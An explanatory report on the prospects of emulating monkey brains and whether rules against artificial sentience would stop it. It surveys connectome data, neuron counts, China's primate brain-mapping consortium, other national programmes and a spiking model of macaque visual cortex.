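# Emulating the Brains of Monkeys and the Precedent of Bans on Great Ape Research

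## What it would mean to emulate a monkey's brain

Brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by running the same internal processes, neuron by neuron, at some chosen level of detail. Researchers have started with very small animals. The Allen Institute, a non-profit in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that scientists think full emulations are possible within three to eight years for a fruit fly and a zebrafish, and in perhaps a few decades for a human. Monkeys lie somewhere in between, and several research programmes, the largest led from China, are already mapping monkey brains.

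Some people want rules against building machines that might be sentient, meaning capable of felt experience and above all of pleasure and suffering. If societies adopted such rules, brain emulation might plausibly halt at the monkey. Hardly anyone doubts that a monkey can suffer, and many countries have already stopped harmful experiments on great apes, which suggests that societies will sometimes give up a line of research for the sake of the animals in it. But the rules might stop emulation earlier, at the mouse or even the fly, or only when someone proposes to emulate a person. They might also have no effect at all. Which outcome is likely depends a good deal on what one means by "emulate", "monkey" and "halt".

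### Atlases, simulations and emulations

A brain atlas is a map of where regions, cells or fibres lie, not a running simulation. The most important kind for emulation is the connectome, a map of the connections in a nervous system. Connectomes vary widely in resolution. A mesoscale map resolves about a thousandth of a millimetre, which is fine enough to follow the fibres that neurons send from one part of the brain to another, but too coarse to show most individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to the next. A synapse-level map resolves some millionths of a millimetre and shows which neuron connects to which, and where. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, gives the side of one image point in such a map as about 15 millionths of a millimetre. At that size, a piece of tissue yields roughly 300,000 times as many data points as at a thousandth of a millimetre,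 so a finished mesoscale map of a monkey's brain is weak evidence that a synapse-level one will follow soon.

Computer models of the brain are usually divided into simulations and emulations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from a 2008 framework by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain when given the same inputs, whether or not its inner workings resemble the brain's. An emulation produces those outputs through the same internal causes. The report illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely invent something plausible, while an emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

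This distinction matters a great deal for rules about sentience. If a monkey's feelings depend on the processes inside its brain, a program that only imitates monkey behaviour convincingly may involve no more suffering than a film of a monkey, while an emulation would run the same processes that accompany pain in the animal. Philosophers dispute whether running those processes on a chip is enough for feeling, and no brain map will settle the question. But the possibility is hard to dismiss, and Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, expect an emulated human brain to raise questions of moral status.

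People can start to worry about the treatment of an emulated animal well before anyone has emulated one, as happened with the fruit fly in September 2026. The Janelia research campus in Virginia, with computing help from Google, had released a wiring map of the male fly's entire central nervous system. Google Research announced the map in *A connectomics milestone*, and *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that it contains over 166,000 neurons. Hobbyists then connected the map to video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration had admitted that it was overtrained on a single music track. Mineault concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Some onlookers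 were still uneasy, and one Reddit user suggested that people were torturing the virtual insect.

How much of a brain must a model reproduce before it counts as one? Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of the same survey, set a minimum. The model must:

- include approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- take its wiring from an accurate synapse-level connectome, where many existing models use statistical rules about which cells tend to connect;
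- distinguish the brain's different cell types;
- treat each neuron as at least a "point neuron", a unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold;
- run at the timescale of spikes, the electrical pulses of about a millisecond with which neurons signal.

The two editions define "approximately all" differently. The long report requires 90% of the neurons, while the web edition requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The wiring requirement is harder to meet, because complete synapse-level connectomes exist only for small animals such as worms and flies. No current model of a monkey's brain can therefore qualify, however many neurons it has.

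In other respects the minimal standard is rather low. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that a model that meets it is only a candidate and may not be accurate. A minimal emulation need not learn, since the list of requirements leaves out changes in the strength of connections. It also leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that alter the working of whole circuits and have much to do with mood and pain. Schons has a stricter standard, which he calls biologically faithful emulation, that adds the growth and pruning of connections, neurons modelled in several compartments, interacting neuromodulators and a virtual body. Anyone drafting a rule against emulated monkeys would have to choose between standards like these, and the choice could change the date at which the rule applied by many years.

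### Wiring, cells and activity

An emulation needs three kinds of data. The first is a map of the wiring between neurons, which comes from dead tissue. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, remove it, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron through them, and people correct its mistakes. By 2025, the largest piece of mouse brain densely reconstructed in this way was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, around 0.2% of the brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses.

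A wiring map doesn't show what the cells do with their connections. Two neurons can have the same shape and the same partners but respond quite differently, because they have different ion channels, transmitters or receptors. Electron microscopes capture little of this molecular detail. The main hope for capturing it is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses, while keeping the chemical labels that identify particular proteins.

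Brain activity has to be recorded in living animals. Modellers use the recordings to set the many numbers that anatomy leaves undetermined, such as the strength of a synapse, and they hold some back to test whether the finished model predicts what the real brain did. Electrodes detect single spikes but record only hundreds or a few thousand cells at a time. Optical methods can record up to about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but they commonly take only 1 to 30 readings a second, which is too slow to detect single spikes. Recording is not always enough, because different settings of a model can often reproduce the same activity. Researchers are therefore interested in optogenetics, which lets them switch chosen neurons on or off with light and see what changes.

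Zanichelli and colleagues point out that these kinds of data will not become available at the same time. A laboratory can spend years imaging preserved dead tissue, but physical limits restrict how many cells anyone can record at once in a living brain. They expect whole-brain recording in mammals to stay extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once in any animal, even the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300. To get around this, they propose learning how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry in worms, fish and flies, then applying those lessons to bigger brains. This may work, but a monkey emulation built this way would rely heavily on inference, and its builders would have few recordings to check it against.

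Mapping the wiring requires at least one dead monkey, and making the recordings requires live ones, often with surgery. Ordinary restrictions on animal experiments could therefore prevent researchers from collecting the data for a monkey emulation before anyone had built a machine that might feel something. Rules against artificial sentience would apply later, when someone built or ran the model.

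### How big the step to a monkey is

The survey by Zanichelli and colleagues has chapters on the worm, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human. Marmosets and macaques appear only in a list of species that the survey could not cover. Neuron counts give a first idea of where they would fit among the other species.

| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
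| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Rounded; complete wiring maps allow a near-direct count | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Mouse | 71 million | Estimate from counted samples | Herculano-Houzel (2011) |
| Marmoset | 636 million | Estimate from counted samples | Herculano-Houzel (2011) |
| Macaque | 6.4 billion | Estimate from counted samples | Herculano-Houzel (2011) |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | Prediction from brain size | *In the Light of Evolution* |
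| Human | 86 billion | Estimate from counted samples; disputed | Herculano-Houzel (2011) |

Most of these numbers come from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, collects the figures for the mouse, the two monkeys and the human. Her laboratory breaks brain tissue down into a suspension of loose cell nuclei and counts the nuclei in samples of it. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, compared the available studies and concluded that the true number of neurons in the human brain could lie anywhere between 61 and 99 billion. The macaque figure is for the rhesus macaque, and the smaller crab-eating macaque has a little over half as many neurons.

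The chimpanzee figure is of another kind, because it rests on no count of a whole chimpanzee brain. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, showed that across primates the mass of the brain, *M*, grows almost in step with its number of neurons, *N*:

*M* ∝ *N*^1.056

In rodents, brain weight rises with the number of neurons to the power of 1.55, so a brain with ten times the neurons is 35 times as heavy, compared with 11 times in primates. The primate rule can be used to estimate a chimpanzee's neuron count from its brain weight. A macaque's brain weighs about 87 grams and a chimpanzee's about 400, and scaling up from the macaque gives about 27 billion neurons, close to the 28 billion that Herculano-Houzel reports in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). For the human brain, the rule predicted 93 billion neurons, and her group counted 86 billion. At least one study has directly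 counted cells in part of a chimpanzee's brain. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* (Miller, Balaram and colleagues, 2014) reports about a billion cells of all types in the primary visual cortex of a single animal.

On these figures, a macaque has about 90 times as many neurons as a mouse, and a marmoset about nine times as many. A human has 13 or 14 times as many as a macaque. Measured by neuron count, going from emulating a mouse to emulating a macaque would therefore be a proportionally larger step than going from a macaque to a human.

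The 90% criterion also looks odd given these counts. A macaque model could leave out a tenth of the neurons, about as many as a marmoset has, and still count as a whole brain. The macaque's cerebral cortex, where many researchers look for the basis of conscious experience, has only 1.7 billion neurons, roughly a quarter of the total. A perfect working copy of the cortex alone would therefore fall far short of whole-brain emulation, and a rule that covered only whole-brain emulation would not apply to it.

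Neuron counts are a poor guide to how much an animal feels or understands, though. Elephants have about 257 billion neurons, three times the human number. *The elephant brain in numbers* puts 5.6 billion of them in the cortex, fewer than the 8 or 9 billion it cites as estimates for great apes.

### Monkeys, lesser apes and great apes

Monkeys do not form a single branch of the primate family tree. The ancestors of New World monkeys, which include marmosets, split from the ancestors of Old World monkeys and apes roughly 40 million years ago. Old World monkeys, which include macaques and baboons, and apes then split from each other between 25 and 30 million years ago. Gibbons, or lesser apes, were the first to branch off from the other apes. The great apes are orangutans, gorillas, chimpanzees and bonobos. Biologists also count humans among them, although the laws on ape research exclude humans.

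Macaques are more closely related to chimpanzees and humans than to marmosets. Laws that protect only great apes nevertheless leave both macaques and marmosets open to research. The marmoset has a tenth of the macaque's neurons, so on size alone one would expect it to be the first monkey that anyone could emulate. The first test of public feeling about emulated monkeys might then involve the species less closely related to us.

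### What it would mean for a rule to stop research

Rules against artificial sentience are proposed laws, moratoria or research norms that would forbid or limit building systems that might be sentient. Unlike animal-welfare laws, which protect creatures that already exist, these rules would keep a certain kind of creature from coming into existence. There is no agreed test for sentience in a machine, so the rules have to rely on the possibility of sentience rather than proof. Proposals vary in how strong that possibility must be and in whether they would cover brain emulation at all.

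People who say that such a rule would "stop" emulation at the monkey can mean different things. In the strongest sense, they mean that no laboratory anywhere would emulate a monkey, or skip the monkey and emulate something larger. The rule also has to be the cause, so it would not have stopped emulation if the work ended because the money ran out or because nobody could record enough neurons.

A delay is weaker because laboratories still emulate the monkey once a moratorium expires, or after some years spent on licences and ethical review. It may still be worthwhile, for instance if researchers use the time to find out what sentience depends on.

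A ban can also displace research to a country without one, to another species or to another method. A ban on emulating macaques could lead researchers to emulate more mice, or perhaps to go straight to human brains, for which consenting donors exist. Researchers could also switch to a simulation that reproduces a monkey's behaviour through a different internal mechanism and so falls outside the wording of the ban. Within the country that passed the ban, displacement looks the same as a halt, because local laboratories close their projects in both cases. Distinguishing the two requires looking at what laboratories elsewhere did in the following years.

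## China's programme to map monkey brains

On 20 September 2025, scientists meeting in Shanghai launched the International Consortium for Primate Brain Mapping, the largest attempt so far to chart the brains of monkeys. Its 25-year plan covers marmosets, macaques and humans. For each species, the members want to list every type of brain cell, record which genes each type has switched on, and map where individual cells send their fibres. Marcello Rosa, a neuroscientist at Monash University in Australia and one of the members, calls the scale "mind-blowing" in Science's *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains* (2025). The talks at the launch showed that people were working through the technical problems methodically, though Rosa would otherwise be tempted to dismiss some of the aims as out of reach even in 25 years.

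Researchers have started on the human part of the plan without waiting for the monkey part. The Indian Institute of Technology in Madras is charting cell types in scores of human brains from autopsies, and a group of Asian synchrotron facilities, which produce very intense X-rays, plans to map a human brain at a scale finer than a cell. The consortium also wants to use monkeys because human brains are available only after death and only when people donate them. Andrew Parker, a consortium member at the University of Magdeburg, expects that preserved human tissue will never be as good as animal tissue. If governments banned the monkey work, the mapping of human brains would probably continue, but with poorer material.

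### Members, money and a promise about ethics

Mu-ming Poo, scientific director of the Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai, chairs the consortium. He and another Chinese neuroscientist, Qingming Luo, had earlier started a working group on mapping macaque and marmoset brains within the International Brain Initiative, which links national brain projects. Poo told Zhou (2025), in *Breakthrough could aid brain disease diagnosis, treatment*, that the consortium took more than five years to prepare.

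Science reported nine member institutions, from Australia, China, Germany, Hungary, India, South Korea and Spain, and more than 100 individual members from 25 countries. Tensions with China had kept American institutions from signing, though some American scientists joined as individuals. BGI Group (2025), the Shenzhen genomics company that helped start the consortium, reports 118 members and, unlike Science, lists Harvard Medical School among the leading institutions. BGI may have been listing the employers of individual members, which would fit Zhou's account. Either way, the main laboratories are in China, so an American ban or funding condition would have little direct effect on them.

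At the launch, Poo also released a white paper. According to GMT8 Press' *Brain Atlas Plan for the next ten years has three main goals* (2025), the tasks for the first decade are largely organisational. The members are to build an open network, agree on technical standards and data formats, and share equipment and methods of analysis. They hope eventually to reach three milestones:

- the first mesoscale connectome of a whole primate brain that distinguishes types of cell;
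- an atlas of primate brain cells that combines data on genes, proteins and the chemical marks that control genes, in health and disease and across the lifespan;
- a detailed three-dimensional map of synaptic structure, which researchers would use to look for features of synapses that go with cognition, ageing or disease.

Only the last of these would supply the kind of wiring data that an emulation needs. But GMT8 Press mentions a whole brain only in connection with the mesoscale connectome. Researchers looking for signs of ageing in synapses need good samples from several regions, not every synapse in the animal, so the synaptic map may well be a collection of samples.

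Shanghai and the central government have promised to pay for the consortium, including a central hub that would image tissue, supply research materials and run a website for sharing data. At the launch, Poo said the amounts were still under negotiation, and no figure seems to have been published since. The closest thing to funding news in 2026 is a call for proposals from 国家自然科学基金委员会 (2026), the National Natural Science Foundation of China, under the national programme for brain science and brain-inspired research. The foundation took applications in March and April for projects that must finish by December 2030. The research topics are in an annex, and the notice itself does not mention the consortium. Only institutions in mainland China and certain ones in Hong Kong and Macau could take part, so neither Monash nor Magdeburg could have applied.

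Science reports that Chinese researchers face fewer regulatory barriers to invasive work on living monkeys, and that Poo vowed to meet or exceed the ethical standards of all member countries. Taken literally, that promise would hold a laboratory in Shanghai to the strictest standard in any member country. Three of those countries belong to the European Union, so European rules on monkeys could apply in China through a research agreement, without any new Chinese law. It's hard to know how much weight to give the promise, since Science mentions no inspections and no penalty for falling short. It also covers only the treatment of animals, not of computer models made from them.

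### Imaging a whole macaque brain

A macaque's brain has more than 200 times the volume of a mouse's. Good microscopes usually take days to image a mouse brain at a resolution of a micrometre, a thousandth of a millimetre. Even at two days per mouse brain, a macaque brain would take more than a year. *High-throughput whole-brain mapping of rhesus monkey at micron resolution* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) showed how to image one within 100 hours. Nature Biotechnology published the work in 2021.

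To follow particular fibres, researchers must start with a living monkey. A surgeon injects a virus that carries the gene for a fluorescent protein. Neurons near the injection make the protein, which spreads along their fibres and later glows under the microscope. In *Mapping brain-wide excitatory projectome of primate prefrontal cortex at submicron resolution*, Yan, Yu and colleagues tried three kinds of virus in macaques. One lit up cell bodies but not distant fibres after five days, and it killed neurons when left for about a month. Another was still active after nine months but marked few fibres. The best was an adeno-associated virus, which doctors also use in gene therapy. After about six weeks, it had marked fibres over several centimetres.

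After the animal dies, technicians preserve its brain, embed it in a supporting material and cut it into a long series of sections. Brain tissue is cloudy, especially where fibres have a fatty coating, so they soak the sections in a clearing solution until light passes through with little scattering. *Whole Brain Mapping of Primates Enters Micron Era* (2021), an account from SIAT, the Shenzhen institute where part of the team works, explains that the team's microscope, VISoR, saves time by keeping the sample in continuous motion instead of stopping it for each picture, as an ordinary microscope does. VISoR coordinates its scanning with the motion so that the images do not blur. SIAT says it is dozens of times as fast as other three-dimensional methods for large samples.

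Each data point in the finished images covers 1 by 1 by 2.5 micrometres. The raw images of two macaque brains came to more than a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. Software fits the sections together into a single volume, and people then trace fibres through it with the computer's help. Xu and colleagues followed fibres from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to the cortex and saw them take surprising turns in the cortical folds.

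These data points are still far too coarse to show which cell connects to which. If synapses were as dense in macaque cortex as in the reconstructed cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, each data point would contain slightly more than one synapse on average, along with parts of many unrelated fibres.

If a country banned surgery on living monkeys but let laboratories use the brains of animals that died for other reasons, researchers could no longer trace fibres with viruses. Electron microscopists could still make synapse-level maps, which are more useful for emulation, because they do not need a glowing label. *SMART brain mapping*, a protocol for imaging marmoset brains with VISoR, treats the viral step as optional. But without some label that picks out a few neurons, it is very difficult to follow a single fibre far among all the others.

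### Tracing neurons one at a time

Now that imaging takes only four days, tracing has become the slow part. In July 2025, Chinese-led teams published ten brain-mapping papers together in Cell and two related journals. Xinhua's *Chinese-led international team releases landmark findings on mesoscale brain mapping research* (2025) reports that over 300 scientists were involved. One of the papers, summarised in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Single-Neuron Projectomes in Macaque Prefrontal Cortex Reveal Primate-Specific Connectivity Principle* (2025), contains the largest set of individually traced macaque neurons.

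The team injected a virus at 19 sites in the prefrontal cortex of crab-eating macaques, a region behind the forehead that is heavily involved in planning and working memory. The injections were designed to label only scattered neurons, because individual fibres can't be distinguished in a densely labelled patch. The team then imaged the brains using a method called fMOST. *Convergent and Divergent Connectivity Patterns of the Arcuate Fasciculus*, a related macaque study, used fMOST with data points of 0.65 by 0.65 by 3 micrometres, about half the volume of VISoR's. Software called Gapr produced a first tracing of each fibre, and a large group of people working on shared data corrected its errors.

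This revealed the complete outgoing paths of 2,231 neurons, fewer than one in a million of those in a macaque's brain. The researchers sorted them into 32 subtypes by where their fibres went. Some subtypes sent fibres to the parietal lobe and others to the temporal lobe. Connections within the prefrontal cortex fell into modules, which the team thinks may support working memory. The researchers also used an AI system to predict the subtypes' functions, such as emotion and movement, from anatomy, but nobody recorded the traced cells' activity while the monkeys were alive.

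The comparison with mice is probably the most useful result for modellers. Prefrontal neurons in the two species connect to similar targets, but the macaque's have longer main fibres, fewer side branches and relatively smaller endings. In macaques, the endings in the striatum (a structure deep in the brain) and in the opposite half of the cortex form separate patches, which the team did not see in mice. A modeller who used rules from the mouse to fill gaps in a monkey's wiring would therefore spread many connections too widely. Because macaque neurons are simpler and more selective, they might be easier to describe with their own rules once researchers have traced enough of them, but two thousand cells from one part of the cortex are too few to tell.

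Brain scans can trace connections in living animals without this surgery, but they cannot distinguish a single long fibre from a relay through several neurons. The usual method, diffusion tractography, uses an MRI scanner to infer the direction of fibre bundles from the movement of water in the tissue. Yan and colleagues compared it with viral tracing in macaques, starting from the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region low on the side of the frontal lobe. The two methods agreed fairly well overall. But the scans suggested a pathway to the occipital lobe, which contains the visual areas, and viral tracing found no direct fibre there. Yan and colleagues think the pathway is a relay, which for an emulation is quite a different circuit from a direct connection. Tractography is also the only way to trace connections in living people, so wiring data from monkeys will remain valuable as a check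 on it, even for researchers mainly interested in the human brain.

### Atlases of cells

The Chinese programme is furthest ahead with cell atlases. Researchers make these by measuring gene activity in large numbers of cells and using the results to sort the cells into types. Newer methods also record where in a slice of tissue each measurement came from. An atlas of the macaque cortex published in 2023 covers 42 million cells, while a whole macaque brain has about 13 billion cells of all kinds. According to Xinmin Weekly (2023), 106 people at 17 institutions produced the atlas.

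Two more atlases followed in 2026. They are the clearest signs of progress since the consortium's launch, though both projects began before it. The marmoset atlas appeared in Science in April. 徐, 谢 and colleagues (2026) report in *人类为什么能思考“我是谁”？* that over 100 people spent four years on it and analysed more than 490,000 single cells. The atlas combines the cell data with brain scans and data on connections. According to BGI's *MCCSTA*, the accompanying database, the main finding is that gene activity changes across the cortex along two opposing gradients. One starts from the areas that first receive sight, sound and touch, and the other from evolutionarily older cortex. The gradients meet in the association areas, which combine information from elsewhere.

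The team also found that gene activity in the marmoset's auditory cortex resembles that in the human one. Liu Shiping, the chief brain scientist at BGI's research institute in Hangzhou, said the marmoset's was more like the human one than the macaque's was, even though macaques are our closer relatives. Marmosets take turns calling to each other, and the researchers suspect that vocal communication shaped both species in the same way.

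*Multimodal brain cell atlas across adult macaque lifespan*, which Poo co-authored, appeared in Cell in August. It covers about 2.95 million cells from eight brain regions of female crab-eating macaques. 刁 (2026) reports 28 animals, aged 5 to 31, in *大脑并非“越老越差”，科学家在猴脑中找到“抗衰密码”*, while 李 and 唐 (2026) report 23 in *大脑如何衰老？*. Only about one captive macaque in a thousand lives to the age of 28. The sharpest molecular changes came between youth and middle age, and ageing most affected the pons and medulla, at the base of the brain. An emulation copies a brain at one moment, so its builders would have to use cell and wiring data from animals of similar age.

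Molecular atlases are also the strongest part of the American effort. In November 2026, a consortium funded by the US National Institutes of Health published an atlas of the basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help to control movement and decisions, in humans, macaques and marmosets. *迄今最详细基底神经节图谱发布，与多种疾病相关* (李, 2026) gives a total of 25.5 million cells, including 3 million from three macaques and 1.5 million from two marmosets. The Transmitter's *New BRAIN Initiative phase spawns basal ganglia ‘parts’* (2026) gives 1.8 million cell nuclei, which seems to cover only the central comparison between species, not the whole set of papers. The Transmitter article describes the atlas as a first proof of concept towards whole-brain atlases of humans and other primates.

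### Primate mapping outside China

American researchers have done less than Chinese researchers to map the wiring of monkey brains. Hongkui Zeng, who directs the Allen Institute for Brain Science, told *Science* that the two countries' efforts were "highly complementary", because the United States had concentrated on molecular studies and had only begun pilot projects in anatomical mapping. The main American wiring programme is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the NIH launched in 2023 to develop ways of mapping connections across whole brains, from mice to humans. One of its centres, led by the imaging researcher Anastasia Yendiki, studies fibre pathways in macaques and humans. *Microstructure-informed common coordinate framework for the macaque brain* (Gonzales, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which Yendiki co-wrote, presents a standard set of coordinates for combining data from different animals.

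BRAIN CONNECTS began with a Chinese participant, the Shenzhen institute behind VISoR, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Global Collaboration to Decode Brain Wiring in Groundbreaking Research* (2023). By the Shanghai launch two years later, the NIH was making collaboration with foreign laboratories harder, although a handful of such projects continued. The American programme is still seeking applicants. The Department of Health and Human Services (2026) posted a new call in May for work towards wiring diagrams of entire brains, and NJIT's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)* lists a reissued call with deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027.

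China's lead in imaging speed may not last. *Expansion-assisted selective plane illumination microscopy for nanoscale imaging of centimeter-scale tissues* describes a different microscope. Its developers swelled and cleared a 1 by 1 by 1.5 centimetre block of motor cortex from a pigtail macaque, and could make out individual neurons that project to the spinal cord, down to the tiny spines on which many synapses sit. Existing methods for mapping pathways in a primate brain require sections 300 micrometres thick, or about 200 sections for a macaque. The developers think a modified version could cover the whole brain in about six thick slabs and map the fibres of its white matter in several days. They have not yet done this, and the map would again be mesoscale.

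Japan chose the marmoset for its national brain-mapping project, Brain/MINDS, in 2014. *A high-throughput neurohistological pipeline for brain-wide mesoscale connectivity mapping* (Lin, Takahashi and colleagues, 2019) describes a pipeline for tracing connections in marmoset brains at the RIKEN research institute near Tokyo. Researchers lift each thin section of brain onto adhesive tape to keep its shape, then image it and align it with the others. Rosa, the Shanghai consortium member, is a co-author. China also has a marmoset project, which has released a series of atlases since 2017. In April 2024, the project's website, Marmoset Brain Mapping (2026), described a mesoscale connectome of the marmoset as "on the way". The group published a method for reconstructing bundles of fibres in primate brains in November 2025, but the website's updates to May 2026 do not announce a finished connectome.

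Researchers at the Stem Cell and Brain Research Institute in Lyon, France, are also mapping a primate brain, as Cortex Mag's *Cartographier le cerveau des animaux* reports. The group is best known for tracing connections in the reverse direction, from the endings of fibres to their cell bodies. They inject a dye into one area of a macaque's cortex, where fibre endings take it up and carry it back, and then count the labelled cells in every other area. This measures how strongly two areas are connected but does not show which neuron in one connects to which in the other. Studies still disagree about some connections between areas. A 2014 study from the group reported sparse direct connections between the frontal and occipital cortex, whereas Yan and colleagues found none. Both may be right, since Yan and colleagues injected only one part of the frontal lobe.

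Researchers have imaged macaque cortex at the scale of synapses only in samples far smaller than the cubic millimetre they have reconstructed in the mouse. Gregg Wildenberg and colleagues, in *Primate neuronal connections are sparse in cortex as compared to mouse* (2021), used electron microscopy to reconstruct 15,748 synapses in the visual cortex of macaques and mice. The macaque neurons received two to five times fewer synapses than similar mouse neurons. If this held throughout the brain, a macaque would have about 90 times as many neurons as a mouse but only about 18 to 45 times as many synapses. But neurons in the macaque's visual cortex are unusually small, so the difference in synapses per neuron is probably less elsewhere. A year later, Sahil Loomba and colleagues included macaque samples in *Connectomic comparison of mouse and human cortex*, a study of how inhibitory neurons connect.

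### What an emulation would still lack

Each kind of map covers part of what a minimal emulation requires.

| Kind of map | What researchers have for monkeys | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cell atlas | Types and gene activity of up to 42 million cells | Which cells connect, and how strongly |
| Whole-brain fluorescence imaging | Paths of labelled fibres at about a micrometre | Unlabelled neurons and nearly all synapses |
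| Single-neuron tracing | Outgoing fibres of 2,231 prefrontal neurons | The receiving cells, and every other neuron |
| Electron microscopy | Synapses in tiny samples of cortex | Long fibres, which leave the sample, and most molecular detail |

None of these maps records the activity of neurons in a living brain. The marmoset project has released functional MRI scans of awake animals, but these scans measure changes in blood flow over seconds, in volumes that contain thousands of cells. They cannot capture the millisecond spikes that a minimal emulation has to reproduce.

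The maps also come from different animals. The lifespan atlas pools more than twenty macaques, the tracing study combines neurons from 19 injection sites, and the basal ganglia atlas mixes two species of macaque. Researchers can place these data in common coordinates to get something like an average monkey. That is fine for studying disease, but an average of several wiring diagrams might not work as a brain, because individuals differ in exactly which neurons connect. A synapse-level map of one animal would avoid this problem for the wiring, though its builders would still have to infer each cell's chemistry from other animals.

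In June 2026, 央视新闻's *全球首次！我国科学家实现单神经元三模态完整解析* reported that Chinese researchers had measured gene activity, shape and function together in single neurons, where laboratories previously had to measure each separately. If the method scales up, it could help modellers predict how a neuron behaves from its shape and genes.

### What the planners want the maps for

The planners mostly talk about disease. The first description of the project in Science and Technology Daily's *Mesoscopic Brain Connectome Project (MBCP)* (2025) promises better diagnosis and treatment of brain disorders, along with "brain-like intelligence and other technologies". International Brain Initiative's *Brain Mapping Working Group* adds the aims of understanding how the primate brain evolved and the principles behind cognition and behaviour. "We want to know the neural architecture underlying all the brain's functions,"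 Poo told Science. In the United States, the stated ultimate goal of the NIH's BRAIN Initiative is to treat and cure human brain disorders.

None of these statements mentions emulating a brain. The closest term is "brain-like intelligence", which in China, as elsewhere, usually refers to chips and AI systems that borrow ideas from the brain. An AI system that copied the modular layout of the macaque's prefrontal cortex without reproducing any monkey's neurons would be at most a simulation under the definitions used here.

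The Shanghai consortium is therefore a mapping project, not an emulation project. A rule against emulating monkeys would barely affect its work, since its members could still make every map in the white paper. The lifespan atlas is already open to anyone through an online portal, and BGI says that the consortium will give priority to an open global database of primate brains. An emulation team in a country without such a rule could use these data without experimenting on monkeys itself, even if the consortium never intended that use.

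## Computer models of the macaque brain and what a full emulation would take

Researchers were modelling parts of the macaque's brain with the wiring data they could find long before the Shanghai consortium began its maps. In August 2025 a Chinese university unveiled a computer named after a monkey because of its size. These systems fall short of an emulation in different ways, which helps in judging how far off an emulated macaque is.

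### Thirty-two patches of visual cortex

A model from the Jülich Research Centre in Germany probably makes the most thorough use of macaque anatomy so far. Schmidt, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *A multi-scale layer-resolved spiking network model of resting-state dynamics*, modelled 32 areas of cortex in one hemisphere, all of which process vision or have strong links to areas that do. Each area is represented by a patch of one square millimetre, with as many neurons as a patch that size has in a real macaque. The model has 4.13 million neurons, about one in 400 of those in the animal's cortex, and 24.2 billion synapses. *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex*, a later paper, explains that the patches are small to keep the model to a manageable size.

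Each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, one of the simplest kinds that modellers use. Its voltage *V* follows the equation

d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *E*)/*τ* + *I*/*C*

where *I* is the current arriving from other neurons and *C* is the cell's capacity to store charge. Without input, the voltage leaks back towards its resting value *E* of −65 millivolts, at a pace set by *τ*, which is 10 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −50 millivolts, the neuron sends a spike, returns to −65 and stays silent for 2 milliseconds. All 4.13 million neurons have the same constants, and no synapse ever changes in strength, so the model cannot learn. Schmidt and colleagues kept the neurons simple on purpose, because they wanted to see how much of the cortex's activity follows from its wiring alone.

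The wiring is partly measured and partly guessed. A database of published tracing studies, CoCoMac, lists which areas connect. For some pairs of areas, cell counts from reverse tracing (the Lyon group's method) also give the strength of the connection. Where nobody had counted, the team relied on the fact that connections thin out with distance. The fit in Schmidt, Bakker and colleagues (2015), in *Full-density multi-scale account of structure and dynamics of macaque visual cortex*, is

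share of labelled neurons = 0.045 × e^(−0.11*d*)

with the distance *d* in millimetres, so a connection loses half its strength about every 6 millimetres. Similar rules filled gaps in the data on which layers of cortex a connection starts and ends in. The proportion of excitatory to inhibitory neurons came from cats. The computer then drew the individual connections at random, with the resulting probabilities. No neuron in the model therefore corresponds to any particular neuron in a macaque. About 35% of each neuron's input comes from parts of the brain outside the model, and streams of random spikes stand in for it.

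With this wiring, the model did not behave much like a brain. Depending on the settings, either the deep layers of cortex fell almost silent or nearly all the neurons fired far too fast. The team worked out mathematically which connections mattered most for stability and adjusted them, changing the number of inputs by 11.3% on average. The anatomical data are uncertain by at least that much, so the adjustment was reasonable. But because the team tuned the model to have plausible firing rates, those rates are not evidence that the wiring is right.

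Comparisons with recordings are better evidence. At their original strength, the connections between areas were too weak for the areas to influence each other much, and at double strength, activity across the whole model became unrealistic. At strengths just below double, bursts of firing spread from area to area, mostly from higher visual areas back towards those that first receive signals from the eyes. The spiking in the model's primary visual cortex then resembled recordings of 140 neurons in a macaque, and the correlations between areas resembled functional MRI scans of six other macaques. All seven animals were lightly anaesthetised. The model receives no visual input and produces no behaviour, so these comparisons show at most that it reproduces some statistics of an idle visual cortex.

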